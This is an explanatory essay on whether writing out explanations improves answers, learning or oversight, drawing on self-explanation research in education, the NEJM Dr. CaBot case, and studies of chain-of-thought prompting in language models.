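# Does producing explanations make AI systems or their human overseers understand better?

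## What would it mean for an explanation to improve understanding?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out reasons for their answers. Developers and regulators hope that a model will be more reliable if it has to produce these reasons, and that people who read them will be better at catching its mistakes. Both hopes have a precedent in education, where students who explain material to themselves tend to learn more than those who don't. In all these settings, an explanation is text that gives the reason for an answer, an action or a fact, whoever writes it.

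On October 8, 2025, the New England Journal of Medicine printed a diagnosis by an AI system for the first time. The patient was a 36-year-old man with sepsis, a dangerous bodily reaction to infection. According to the journal's companion site, NEJM Clinician, an expert physician and the system, "Dr. CaBot", worked from the same case presentation and initial images, and neither had access to the other's reasoning. Dr. CaBot, which runs on OpenAI's language model o3, lists conditions that could explain the findings, then narrows the list to the most likely one, giving its reasons. Caruso, in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, quotes the editors' warning that nobody had checked the discussion for correctness and that the journal had left in any factual errors for readers to judge.

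A physician with such a page in hand might hope for any of these:

- The diagnosis is better because the system wrote out its reasons.
- The system learned something by writing them, and will do better on later patients.
- The physician now knows how the system works, well enough to foresee what it would recommend for a slightly different patient.
- The physician can tell whether this diagnosis is right.

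Explanations could improve an AI system's answers, the system itself, its overseers' ability to predict it, or their ability to tell whether it is right. Evidence for one of these improvements is not evidence for another. Writing out reasons might improve a diagnosis without changing the system that made it, and a physician could learn to predict an AI's diagnoses without learning which ones are correct.

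US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, on several conditions. One is that the software must be meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, says that software for urgent decisions fails this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review and haste worsens automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. The guidance also recommends showing a plain description of the method, the data behind it, the results of validation studies, and what is known and missing about the patient. Much of that list concerns how often the software is right and for which kinds of patient, so it is rather different from a page of reasons for one diagnosis.

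### How a language model writes and how it learns

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. So everything the model has already written is part of the input for what it writes next.

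The order of answer and reasons therefore matters. Suppose a model answers a question q with an answer a and reasons r. If it writes the reasons first, it produces them with probability p(r | q) and then the answer with probability p(a | q, r), so the reasons can change the answer. Reasons written this way are a chain of thought. If the model writes the answer first, it produces the answer from p(a | q) and then the reasons from p(r | q, a). These reasons are a post-hoc explanation, which cannot have influenced the answer but can influence whatever the model writes afterwards. Many current models do both, writing a long chain of thought and then an answer with a tidy account of the reasons, which may or may not follow the chain of thought.

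Training sets a model's weights. The developer feeds in existing text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token that actually came next. This lowers the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens). Developers first do this on a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set, such as medical cases that each come with the correct diagnosis and an expert's reasons. Reasons included with a training example are called a rationale. Developers also train models by scoring whole replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more probable.

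An ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights once training ends, so o3 was the same after Dr. CaBot wrote its pages about the man with sepsis. Carrying anything over to the next patient would take a further step, such as fine-tuning on those pages or adding them to the library the system searches.

Reading a good explanation and writing one are quite different activities for a student, but the difference nearly disappears when a model is trained. Training a model on a text adjusts it to make it more likely to produce that text, token by token, so a model trained on a textbook's explanations is also being trained to write them. Some of the distinction remains, because the explanations can come from a person or from the model itself, and because a developer can put the explanation in the input and compute the training signal on the answer alone. The model then benefits from the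 explanation without being trained to produce it. The closest equivalent to a student who only reads is probably a model that has an explanation in its prompt and is not trained at all, though it retains nothing afterward.

### What can change when nothing new comes in

Explaining adds no data. A patient's record, for example, contains the same facts after someone writes a page of reasons about it, so one can fairly ask what the explanation could have improved.

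Information theory makes the puzzle precise. Let W be the patient's actual condition, D everything the system has to go on (the record and whatever training left in its weights), and E an explanation that the system computes from D. Write I(W; D) for the amount by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about W. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives I(W; E) ≤ I(W; D), so the explanation cannot be more informative about the condition than D already was. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) contrast this result with cases where computation clearly seems to produce something, such as AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and no human examples. They argue that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would know every consequence of the rules from the start. Because real learners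 have limited computing power, they define a quantity, epiplexity, for the structure that such a learner can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, though they note that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular new task.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, had reached a similar answer about human learning. She uses "learning by thinking" to mean learning without new input from outside, as in a thought experiment or an attempt to explain something to oneself. In her plainest example, someone knows that today is Wednesday and that a certain campus parking lot is off limits on Wednesdays, but has not realised that they should avoid the lot today. The driver has the necessary facts but still lacks the conclusion in a form that can guide what they do.

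Lombrozo argues that how easily information can be used depends on its form. It is harder to tell whether a number is even in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones, and the methods people use to add Arabic numerals don't work on Roman ones. On this account, explaining takes information that was usable only through a particular habit or procedure and puts it into a form that can be used in reasoning and speech. The result may be corrective, as when a person tries to explain how a zipper works and discovers that they can't, or generative, as when a student explains a set of examples and arrives at a rule that covers them all.

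Lombrozo extends this to machines with an exchange in which a user asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whether 420 is 60% of 700. The model answered no, wrote out the multiplication, got 420, and changed its answer. She counts that as learning, and it is under her definition (new knowledge or a new ability, with no outside input). But while the exchange produced a better answer, it didn't make the model more reliable, because the weights stayed the same and GPT-4 could have made the same mistake in a new conversation.

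Thinking doesn't guarantee truth either. Lombrozo expects its conclusions to be somewhat reliable only to the extent that evolution, experience or design has shaped the process to reflect the world. People who explain tend to favour accounts with few root causes, and she treats that preference as a hidden premise in their reasoning. For example, the premise will mislead a physician who looks for a single disease behind all of a patient's symptoms when the patient has two.

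In one of her cases, a child checks inside a shoe before putting it on, purely in imitation of a parent. When someone asks why, the child says there might be spiders. If spiders are the reason for the family's custom, the child has learned that reason by giving a false explanation of their own behaviour.

### Tests for understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly in a student or a neural network, so it is more practical to define it by what people can measure. The usual measurements don't require deciding whether a language model comprehends anything.

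The easiest effect to test is whether explaining improves the answer at hand. An experimenter can give the same model the same questions with and without the written reasons and compare accuracy. Lasting learning takes more care to test. Mayer (2011), in *Applying the Science of Learning to Undergraduate Science Education*, distinguishes retention tests, in which learners recall or recognise the material, from transfer tests, in which they use it in a new situation. Good retention with poor transfer is rote learning, and Mayer reserves "understanding" for what transfer tests measure. Both tests also work for a model after fine-tuning. In a retention test, the model reproduces what the training texts contained. In a transfer test, it handles new cases, the hardest being out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike any it trained on. The explanation has to be absent from the prompt during either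 test, or the experimenter is again measuring whether it improves the answer at hand. Teachers face the same problem. The review *Learning versus performance* (2015) argues that how well people do during instruction is often an unreliable guide to what they will retain.

One measure of a reader's understanding is simulatability, which is how far an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose an AI writes that it set aside a heart valve infection because a heart scan was normal. A physician who takes that at face value will predict that the AI would reconsider the infection if the scan were abnormal, and an experimenter can test this by changing the scan and rerunning the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalises the idea, judging an explanation by whether it supports predictions about inputs other than the original one and whether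 those predictions come true. The reader may also conclude that the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the observer predicts twice, first from the original question and answer alone and then with the explanation added. The first round matters because an observer who assumes that the model is competent can often predict its answer by working out the correct one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives this two-round task both to people and to other language models.

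Telling right answers from wrong ones requires a different property, verifiability, which is how much an explanation helps a reader check whether the answer is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates it with a maze. Given only an AI's answer that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze alone. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it in seconds without needing to know how the AI found it. A path that runs through a wall proves the explanation bad, but another path may still exist. By contrast, a program that rates the mood of a film review might highlight the words that most influenced its rating. Even if the highlights accurately reflect how the program works, the reader still has to decide unaided whether the rating is right. Most explanations fall somewhere between these two cases. A physician can look up an article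 that an AI cites in support of a diagnosis, but has much less to go on when the AI only shows that it gave one finding more weight than another.

Knowing how a model behaves therefore doesn't automatically expose its errors. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes two boundaries, one between the true yes-cases and the true no-cases, and one between the cases the model labels yes and those it labels no. Errors are the cases that fall between the two boundaries. An explanation that comes only from the model can help a reader locate the model's boundary, but the reader needs some knowledge of the task to locate the true one. This argument assumes that the model's output is already the best it could produce from what it contains. That assumption may not always hold when a language model writes out its reasons, because they can include a fact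 or a calculation that its answer failed to use, as happened with GPT-4's multiplication.

Error detection also needs careful scoring, because overall accuracy can completely hide overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Suppose an AI makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, a physician accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Overruling a wrong yes-or-no answer produces the right one, so the physician is correct 60 + 10 = 70 times. If explanations then persuade the physician to accept every answer, the physician is correct 80 times but catches none of the AI's errors, down from ten. This is one reason Fok and Weld ask for complementary performance, in which person and AI together do better than either would alone. The physician who accepts everything doesn't meet that standard, because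 they only match the AI's accuracy.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is also useful to measure, both for the model and for the reader. When someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence are right. But if 80 out of 100 answers are right, a physician who assigns 80% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated and still cannot pick out a single mistake.

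These measures don't test whether an explanation is an honest record of how the answer came about. In the standard terms, given by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output and plausible if it convinces people. Dr. CaBot searches several thousand earlier case discussions to reproduce an expert's style, which should make its explanations more plausible but doesn't affect whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying reasons convincing, and assumes they are the model's own. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

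They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore keep human ratings out of any test of faithfulness, since a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

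That leaves indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation identifies as decisive and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that each test relies on its own assumptions, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes working definitions that produce different rankings of the same explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to pass every test, because any account simpler than the model must leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and kind of input.

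## Do people learn more when they explain?

Research on self-explanation, which means explaining study material to oneself, took shape in 1989 with *Self-Explanations*, in which Chi, Bassok and colleagues followed eight people who had never taken a college physics course as they learned mechanics from a standard textbook. The students spent between 8 and 29 hours on it in the laboratory over several weeks, and had to answer questions on each chapter correctly before going on. After reading the chapter on forces, they talked aloud while studying three worked examples (problems printed with their solutions), then solved 19 new problems.

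Worked examples tend to give the steps of a solution without the reasons. In one of the three, a block hangs from strings that meet at a knot. The second line of the solution is to treat the knot as the body under study, but the book gives no reason. The reason is that the knot is at rest, so the forces on it must cancel, which gives equations for the pull in each string. A student who misses this can still copy the solution, but will probably struggle when the next problem looks different.

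The researchers compared the four students who did best on the new problems, averaging 82%, with the four who did worst, averaging 46%. While reading the examples, the better solvers had made about 15 remarks per example justifying a step, such as by giving its purpose or the conditions under which it applies, while the weaker solvers had made fewer than three. About a third of the better solvers' explanations drew on Newton's laws, compared with almost none of the weaker solvers'. Both groups had stated the laws equally well in a test before they saw the examples, so Chi and colleagues could argue that the better solvers hadn't simply understood the chapter better beforehand.

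But the study had eight students and didn't control who explained, so it couldn't show that explaining caused the better scores. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, points out that explaining may be an effect of learning well. Someone who already understands a solution has more to say about it.

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence textbook passage about the human circulatory system, with each sentence on its own sheet of paper. Ten pupils read the passage twice. The other 14 read it once and had to explain each sentence as they went. According to *Self-Explaining 2*, a Seneca lesson for teachers, the prompts had pupils consider what new information a line gave them, how it related to what they had already read, and whether it raised a question.

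From the test before reading to the test after, scores rose by 32 percentage points for pupils who explained and by 22 for those who read the passage twice. On the hardest questions, which needed facts that the passage never stated, the gains were 22.6 points with explaining and 12.5 without. One of these questions asked why a hole in the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart, would make oxygen delivery less efficient. The passage describes the septum and the route of the blood, but pupils had to work out that the wall keeps oxygen-rich blood from mixing with the rest.

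Many of the explanations were wrong. The researchers compared four pupils who explained a great deal with four who explained little, counting only remarks that went beyond the text. The prolific four averaged 87 such remarks, of which 61 were correct, and the other four averaged 29, of which 14 were correct. All of the prolific four finished with a correct picture of how blood circulates, even though roughly three in ten of their explanations had been mistaken. (This comparison has the same weakness as the 1989 study, since the pupils themselves determined how much they explained.)

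There are other reasons to be careful with the 1994 result. Chi and colleagues had the second group read the passage twice to make study time roughly equal, but the pupils who explained took 2 hours 5 minutes on average, and the others 1 hour 6 minutes. The experimenter also asked the explaining pupils to clarify vague remarks and, at 22 points in the passage, to say what a part of the circulatory system was for. Many of the hardest test questions depended on knowing what a part was for, so some of the advantage may have come from the experimenter's questions. The ten-point difference combines the effects of explaining, the extra time and the experimenter's prompting.

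### How large the effect is

Studies of self-explanation use different tests, so researchers convert each result into an effect size before averaging them. The usual choice here is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

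A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and four colleagues combined 69 comparisons, covering 5,917 learners, between people who were instructed or prompted to explain to themselves and people who were not. The average effect was g = 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the explaining group would score higher than about 71% of the comparison group.

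The results varied a good deal between studies, more than chance would produce. Unpublished failures could also have inflated the average. Bisra calculates that it would take 274 missing studies with no effect to pull the average below 0.1, which is good evidence that explaining has some effect. It's weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because by similar arithmetic about two dozen such studies would lower the average from 0.55 to 0.4.

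Bisra also sorted the studies by what the prompt asked for:

| Prompt asks the learner to | Comparisons | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define or elaborate a named concept | 13 | 0.87 | 0.56 to 1.18 |
| Explain a part of the material, such as the last paragraph | 12 | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.90 |
| Justify someone else's choice or decision | 8 | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.63 |
| Justify their own choice or decision | 20 | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.57 |
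| Explain their own planning or performance | 3 | 0.19 | −0.07 to 0.46 |

Justifying one's own choice is the closest of these to what developers ask of a model, and it has one of the smaller effects. But the effects in the table come from different studies, which also differed in subject, age group and test. After Bisra corrected for the number of comparisons, concept prompts no longer had a statistically clear advantage over justification prompts. They still had one over prompts about planning and performance, though only three studies used those.

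How much people learn may also depend on how specific the prompt is. In an online experiment by Bisra, 126 people read short passages with a generic prompt to explain, prompts that named particular content, or no prompt. Those with the generic prompt did best on short-answer questions, but the groups did not differ detectably in how much of the passage they recalled.

### Is it the explaining, or what comes with it?

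A student who explains a passage has the explanation to learn from as well as the passage, while a student who only reads has just the passage. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study*, a project page from a learning-research centre in Pittsburgh, raises the possibility that students would learn just as much if they were given the explanations. Bisra calls this the coverage hypothesis, which predicts that self-explanation will have no advantage over a good explanation from a teacher or textbook.

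People seem to learn more from producing explanations than from receiving them. In the six comparisons with groups that received scripted explanations, self-explanation had an advantage of g = 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.53. The advantage was 0.67 over groups that received nothing extra. LearnLab's preliminary results also favoured students who produced their own explanations. The benefit therefore appears to come partly from the content of the explanation and partly from producing it, though six comparisons are not many and individual experiments disagree. In one that Bisra describes, the two approaches did equally well on retention and transfer, but learners who received explanations did better on questions that required inference. In another, the two approaches did equally well, but learners did better still when they compared their own explanation with the supplied one.

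Study time is harder to rule out. In 16 of Bisra's comparisons, the explaining group took detectably longer, and the average effect was 0.72. In the five where the groups took about the same time, it was 0.41. The remaining studies mostly didn't report times, and the difference between 0.72 and 0.41 could be due to chance. If the difference is real, extra study time accounts for a substantial part of the average gain. One experiment on elementary-school mathematics gave the comparison group extra practice problems to fill the spare time, and the two groups then performed about equally well on most measures.

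A meta-analysis of mathematics learning supports a more guarded conclusion than Bisra's overall figure. Prompting students to explain brought small to moderate improvements in carrying out procedures, understanding concepts and applying procedures to new problems, as measured immediately after the lesson. These improvements did not depend on whether researchers had equalised study time, which counts against extra time being the whole explanation. Training students to explain, or giving their explanations some structure, increased the gains. There was much less evidence that prompting works reliably in ordinary classrooms or that the gains last.

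That is a serious gap if the goal is lasting learning, because scores right after a lesson are a poor guide to what students retain.

### Explaining to someone else

Bisra left out studies in which learners explained to another person. A separate literature covers those, much of it inspired by the old claim that the best way to learn something is to teach it. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of small groups learning mathematics or computing. Pupils who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving such explanations had few significant links with achievement. Again, this may be because the pupils who already understood most did the explaining.

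Fiorella, in *Learning by Teaching*, separates teaching into preparing, explaining and interacting with the audience, any of which might help the teacher learn. Experiments can isolate the effect of preparing by telling students they will have to teach and then not making them do it. *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (2018), a meta-analysis of 28 studies by the psychologist Keiichi Kobayashi, gives an effect size of 0.35 for preparing alone and 0.56 for preparing and then teaching, both compared with studying without expecting to teach.

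Researchers later pooled 14 studies in which all the students expected to teach but only some did. Those who taught had an advantage of 0.38, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.60. This comparison gives a better estimate of the effect of teaching itself than subtracting one of the earlier figures from the other, because those figures come from partly different studies.

In the same work, students who studied without knowing they would have to teach, and then taught, learned no more than students who only studied (g = −0.02). Those who had known in advance learned more (g = 0.48). Explaining seems to help mainly when people have studied with the explanation in mind, perhaps because they have already looked for the main points and noticed what they couldn't account for. An earlier estimate of the benefit of unannounced teaching, by Kobayashi (2019) in *Interactivity*, was 0.23, but it came from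 only two groups of students.

The benefits of teaching may also last longer than those of preparing to teach. In experiments Fiorella describes, college students studied the Doppler effect, the change in a siren's pitch as it passes, and some then taught it on video to an imaginary student. On an immediate test, students who had only prepared to teach did about as well as those who had taught. On a later test, those who had taught did best, and those who had only prepared to teach did no better than those who had prepared for an exam. Another team did find a lasting benefit from preparing to teach, so this isn't settled.

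People seem to learn more from teaching when they have a live audience. Kobayashi found an effect of 0.84 for preparing and then teaching someone face to face, compared with 0.48 for preparing and then teaching through video or writing. The two experiments that compared face-to-face teaching with video directly also both favoured the live audience. Listeners' questions may be part of the reason, but one study found a benefit even when the listener only listened. Among four- and five-year-olds who had just learned to solve pattern problems, those who explained the solutions to their silent mothers did better on new kinds of problem than those who explained them to themselves. Knowing that someone is there may be enough to make people explain more carefully.

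### Writing an explanation and recalling the text

Written explanations are the closest human counterpart to what a language model produces, and the evidence that they help people learn is among the weakest. In *Learning by writing explanations*, Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide (2021) gave 147 university students, none of them studying medicine, a text about endocarditis, an inflammation of the heart's inner lining. The researchers then took the text away and randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group wrote an explanation for an imaginary trainee nurse, another wrote one for themselves, a third wrote down everything they could remember, and the fourth did unrelated puzzles.

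On a test of the concepts, the four groups scored between 44% and 46%. On questions that applied the concepts to other illnesses, such as whether endocarditis can cause a stroke, scores ranged from 28% for those who wrote to Martina to 34% for those who explained to themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. Both explaining groups had spent more time on their task than the puzzle group, but neither scored reliably better.

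The students' explanations suggest why. They covered only about a third of the text's main concepts and included about one elaboration, meaning a link to something the student already knew, for every twenty students. Although prompted to explain, the students mostly wrote partial summaries. Fiorella writes that people who have to explain something to others often just restate it. Unlike the pupils in the 1994 study, these students didn't have the passage in front of them or an experimenter asking what they meant.

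In a second experiment, 50 students in a real course each took part in all the conditions. This time, explaining to themselves improved their performance on the transfer questions, but explaining to an imaginary reader did not. Lachner and colleagues then combined their results with earlier ones and estimated the effect of explaining to an imaginary student at 0.22, with spoken explanations helping more than written ones. They suspect that writing for a reader takes attention away from the subject.

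The comparison with plain recall matters because anyone who explains a text from memory has to recall it, and recalling something makes it easier to remember later, with or without explaining. In an experiment that Fiorella reports, some students taught the Doppler lesson from memory, some taught it with notes, and others wrote down what they remembered. On a delayed test, both groups that had worked from memory beat the group that had taught with notes. In that experiment, most of the benefit appears to have come from recall.

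Other evidence suggests that explaining has a benefit beyond that of recall. Lachner and colleagues describe a study in which medical students learned four topics, each in a different way, to separate the effects of recalling and self-explaining. Both helped, recall considerably more, and students did best when they combined the two. In the 1994 study, pupils explained each sentence with the text in front of them and could look back at it during the final test. Recall can't easily account for their advantage, although extra time might.

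### What the listener finds out

Clinicians often ask patients to explain things, partly to check what the patients have understood. In a practice called teach-back, a nurse who has told a patient how to take a new medicine asks the patient to repeat the instructions in their own words. If the patient says two tablets when the nurse said one, the nurse explains again and asks once more.

In teach-back, a patient repeats a nurse's instructions in their own words. Recalling the dose and putting it into words may help the patient remember it, and the nurse can catch a mistake that would have gone unnoticed if the patient had only nodded. A trial that compares teach-back with ordinary instructions measures both benefits together, along with the effect of hearing the instructions a second time. To separate them, researchers would need another group of patients who say the instructions aloud without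 being corrected. If that group did no better than patients who only listened, the benefit of teach-back would come from the nurse's corrections.

The 1994 study shows that an explanation can reveal the speaker's specific misunderstandings to a listener. Before the pupils read anything, Chi and colleagues asked them to describe the circulatory system and drew a diagram of what each one seemed to believe. One pupil thought that blood returned to the heart to be cleaned and resupplied with oxygen, and didn't mention the lungs. A low test score would have shown that this pupil was confused without identifying the mistake.

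In both cases the listener already knows the right answer. People who read an AI system's explanation often don't, so they may learn much less from it than a nurse learns from listening to a patient, even when the explanation is clear. A fluent account can mislead even an expert listener, because a patient may repeat an instruction almost word for word without understanding what to do if they miss a dose.

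### Why explaining might work

The simplest account is that explaining makes people draw inferences. No textbook can state every connection between the parts of the heart, so readers have to infer some, and a prompt to explain makes them more likely to do so. Chi and colleagues traced the sources of the pupils' inferences and found that about 41% connected the current sentence to an earlier one, while 30% connected it to common sense or background knowledge, as when a pupil compared the septum to a wall. The pupils who explained most were also more likely to connect sentences from different topics, such as the structure of the heart and the vessels that leave it. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a follow-up to the 1989 physics study, reports that students produced explanations mainly by applying a general principle from the chapter to the case at hand or by generalising from the example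 to something the chapter hadn't stated.

Explaining may also reveal gaps, as in Lombrozo's example of the zipper. A student who can't explain why the knot is the right body to consider learns what to reread. Bisra suggests that a generic prompt lets learners explain whatever they find unclear, while a prompt about specific content may direct them to something they already understand. This would fit the result of the online experiment.

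But gaps are easier to notice than mistakes. A pupil who has never heard of the septum knows that something is missing, while one who believes that the heart cleans the blood can explain this complete story without hesitation and has no reason to doubt it. According to Bisra, more than half of the pupils in the 1994 study had coherent but wrong models of this kind. About two-thirds of those who explained went on to reach the correct model, but they had an accurate text in front of them that contradicted their beliefs. If they had explained from memory, they might have become more confident in the wrong story.

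Explaining may also lead people to look for general rules, like the student in Lombrozo's account who finds one that covers a whole set of examples. That would explain the gains on transfer tests.

The same habit can also hinder learning. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) ran two experiments in which people learned to sort examples into categories, one with artefacts and one with people. When the apparent pattern had exceptions, those who had to explain the examples learned worse than those who did not, because they held on to the broad pattern. A pupil learning about circulation could make a similar mistake. Asked why veins carry blood that is low in oxygen, the pupil may reason that the body has used up the oxygen by the time the blood comes back. That explanation works for nearly every vein, but the pulmonary veins carry oxygen-rich blood from the lungs. A pupil who had only memorised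 a list of vessels might get the pulmonary veins right.

So the benefit depends partly on whether the subject has a simple rule to find, and partly on what the learner has to explain. The mathematics research recommends having students explain correct solutions, or explain why a common misconception is wrong, since otherwise they may put their effort into defending an error. It also warns that a prompt to explain can draw attention away from other things students need to learn. This may be a particular problem for beginners, who Bisra notes can have trouble following new material while explaining it. Bisra adds that having to explain every sentence is tedious.

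## Does a model answer better when it writes an explanation first?

Writing an explanation first can help a language model answer a question, because the explanation becomes part of the input for its answer. The model retains nothing afterward, unlike a student, who may still remember a passage a week after explaining it. Explaining first helps a lot with some kinds of question and little or not at all with others, and it makes some answers worse.

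### Why written steps can help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model with 64 layers does 64 rounds of calculation for each token, whether it is completing a greeting or a multiplication problem. If a problem needs more consecutive rounds than that, the model has to spread them over several tokens.

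Suppose someone asks a model for 47 × 86 and wants only the number. The model has to start writing 4,042 after a single pass through its layers, but even the first digit depends on nearly the whole calculation, because a carry near the end makes it a 4 rather than a 3. If the model can write out its working, it can start with 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. Each step is easier than the original problem, and the model can use the earlier results without recalculating them.

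*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) puts this in mathematical terms by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, where depth is the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence. If the transformer can write T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought helped greatly on tasks such as squaring a number repeatedly, where each step uses the previous result. According to an overview of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can perform any computation a computer can.

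These theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do as inputs grow longer. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, and a model could still get 47 × 86 right in one step, for example by having memorised the product.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) looked for the same bottleneck in ordinary test questions, using three fairly small models from 2024. The models either had room for little more than the answer or could write up to 2,048 tokens of working. As problems required more consecutive steps, accuracy fell without working but stayed roughly level with it. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, working raised the largest model's accuracy from 40% to 94%.

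### Why the order matters

Now suppose the model answers 4,132 and then explains. Even if the explanation has no errors and arrives at 4,042, it can't improve the result unless the model is allowed to revise its answer. If the model does revise, it produces a second answer, a′, with probability p(a′ | q, a, r), and the explanation r works as a chain of thought for that answer. This is how GPT-4 corrected itself about 60% of 700. But the input also includes the wrong first answer, which may lead the model to produce a justification for it.

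*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made chain of thought popular, tested whether models answer better when they write out their steps first. Each prompt contained eight solved word problems before a new question. In the standard prompt, the solved problems showed only the answers. In the chain-of-thought prompt, they also showed the steps, and the model imitated the format. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the standard prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The largest models' accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled with chain-of-thought prompts.

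When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning steps after the answer, the models did about as well as with no steps at all. The prompt still contained the same reasoning, so the benefit can't have come just from reminding the models of relevant facts. Having the models first write a row of dots equal in length to the equation they needed didn't help either. Writing only the equation before the answer helped with problems of one or two steps but did little for GSM8K, perhaps because much of the difficulty there is turning the story into an equation.

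In 2022, writing out steps before answering helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. That limit has since disappeared. The smallest model in Kurtulush's study, with about 7 billion weights, gained 68 percentage points on GSM8K when it wrote out steps first.

### Which questions benefit

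*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that a chain of thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. The average gain was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without one, although many researchers had come to expect it to help with almost any kind of reasoning. Sprague and colleagues don't count that difference as an improvement, because writing out steps takes extra computation that a developer could use to generate several direct answers and combine them.

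Their own tests, of 14 models on 20 sets of questions, showed the same pattern. Writing an explanation first raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension. One of the common-sense questions asks where along a river an upright cup would catch water on a dry day. The answer is a waterfall, and finding it doesn't take much step-by-step reasoning.

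The most telling result comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. As much as 95% of the gain on it came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's reply. An average improvement on a mixed exam can therefore say very little about most of its subjects. Kurtulush's smaller study agrees, with gains of 54 to 68 points on mathematics and 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and a set of school science questions. (The models may have seen some of the science questions in training, which would leave little for reasoning to add.)

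Sprague and colleagues also separated setting up a problem from carrying out the calculation, and found that much of the benefit of writing an explanation first came from the calculation. Models did better still when they wrote a formal plan and passed it to a separate program to solve. A model should therefore do better on 47 × 86 by using a calculator than by writing an explanation.

Medical diagnosis requires recalling facts and sometimes ruling out possibilities one at a time. These results suggest that writing out reasons would help more with ruling out possibilities than with recalling facts, though neither study measured that directly.

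### How accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning

Sprague and colleagues studied models that were prompted to reason. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, often thousands of tokens, before answering. For these models, the choice is usually how much reasoning to allow.

More reasoning helps up to a point. In an early example, *s1* (2025), a model solved 57% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when it used about 7,320 tokens of reasoning, but the gains eventually levelled off. Accuracy can also fall as reasoning gets longer, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the typical curve as an inverted U.

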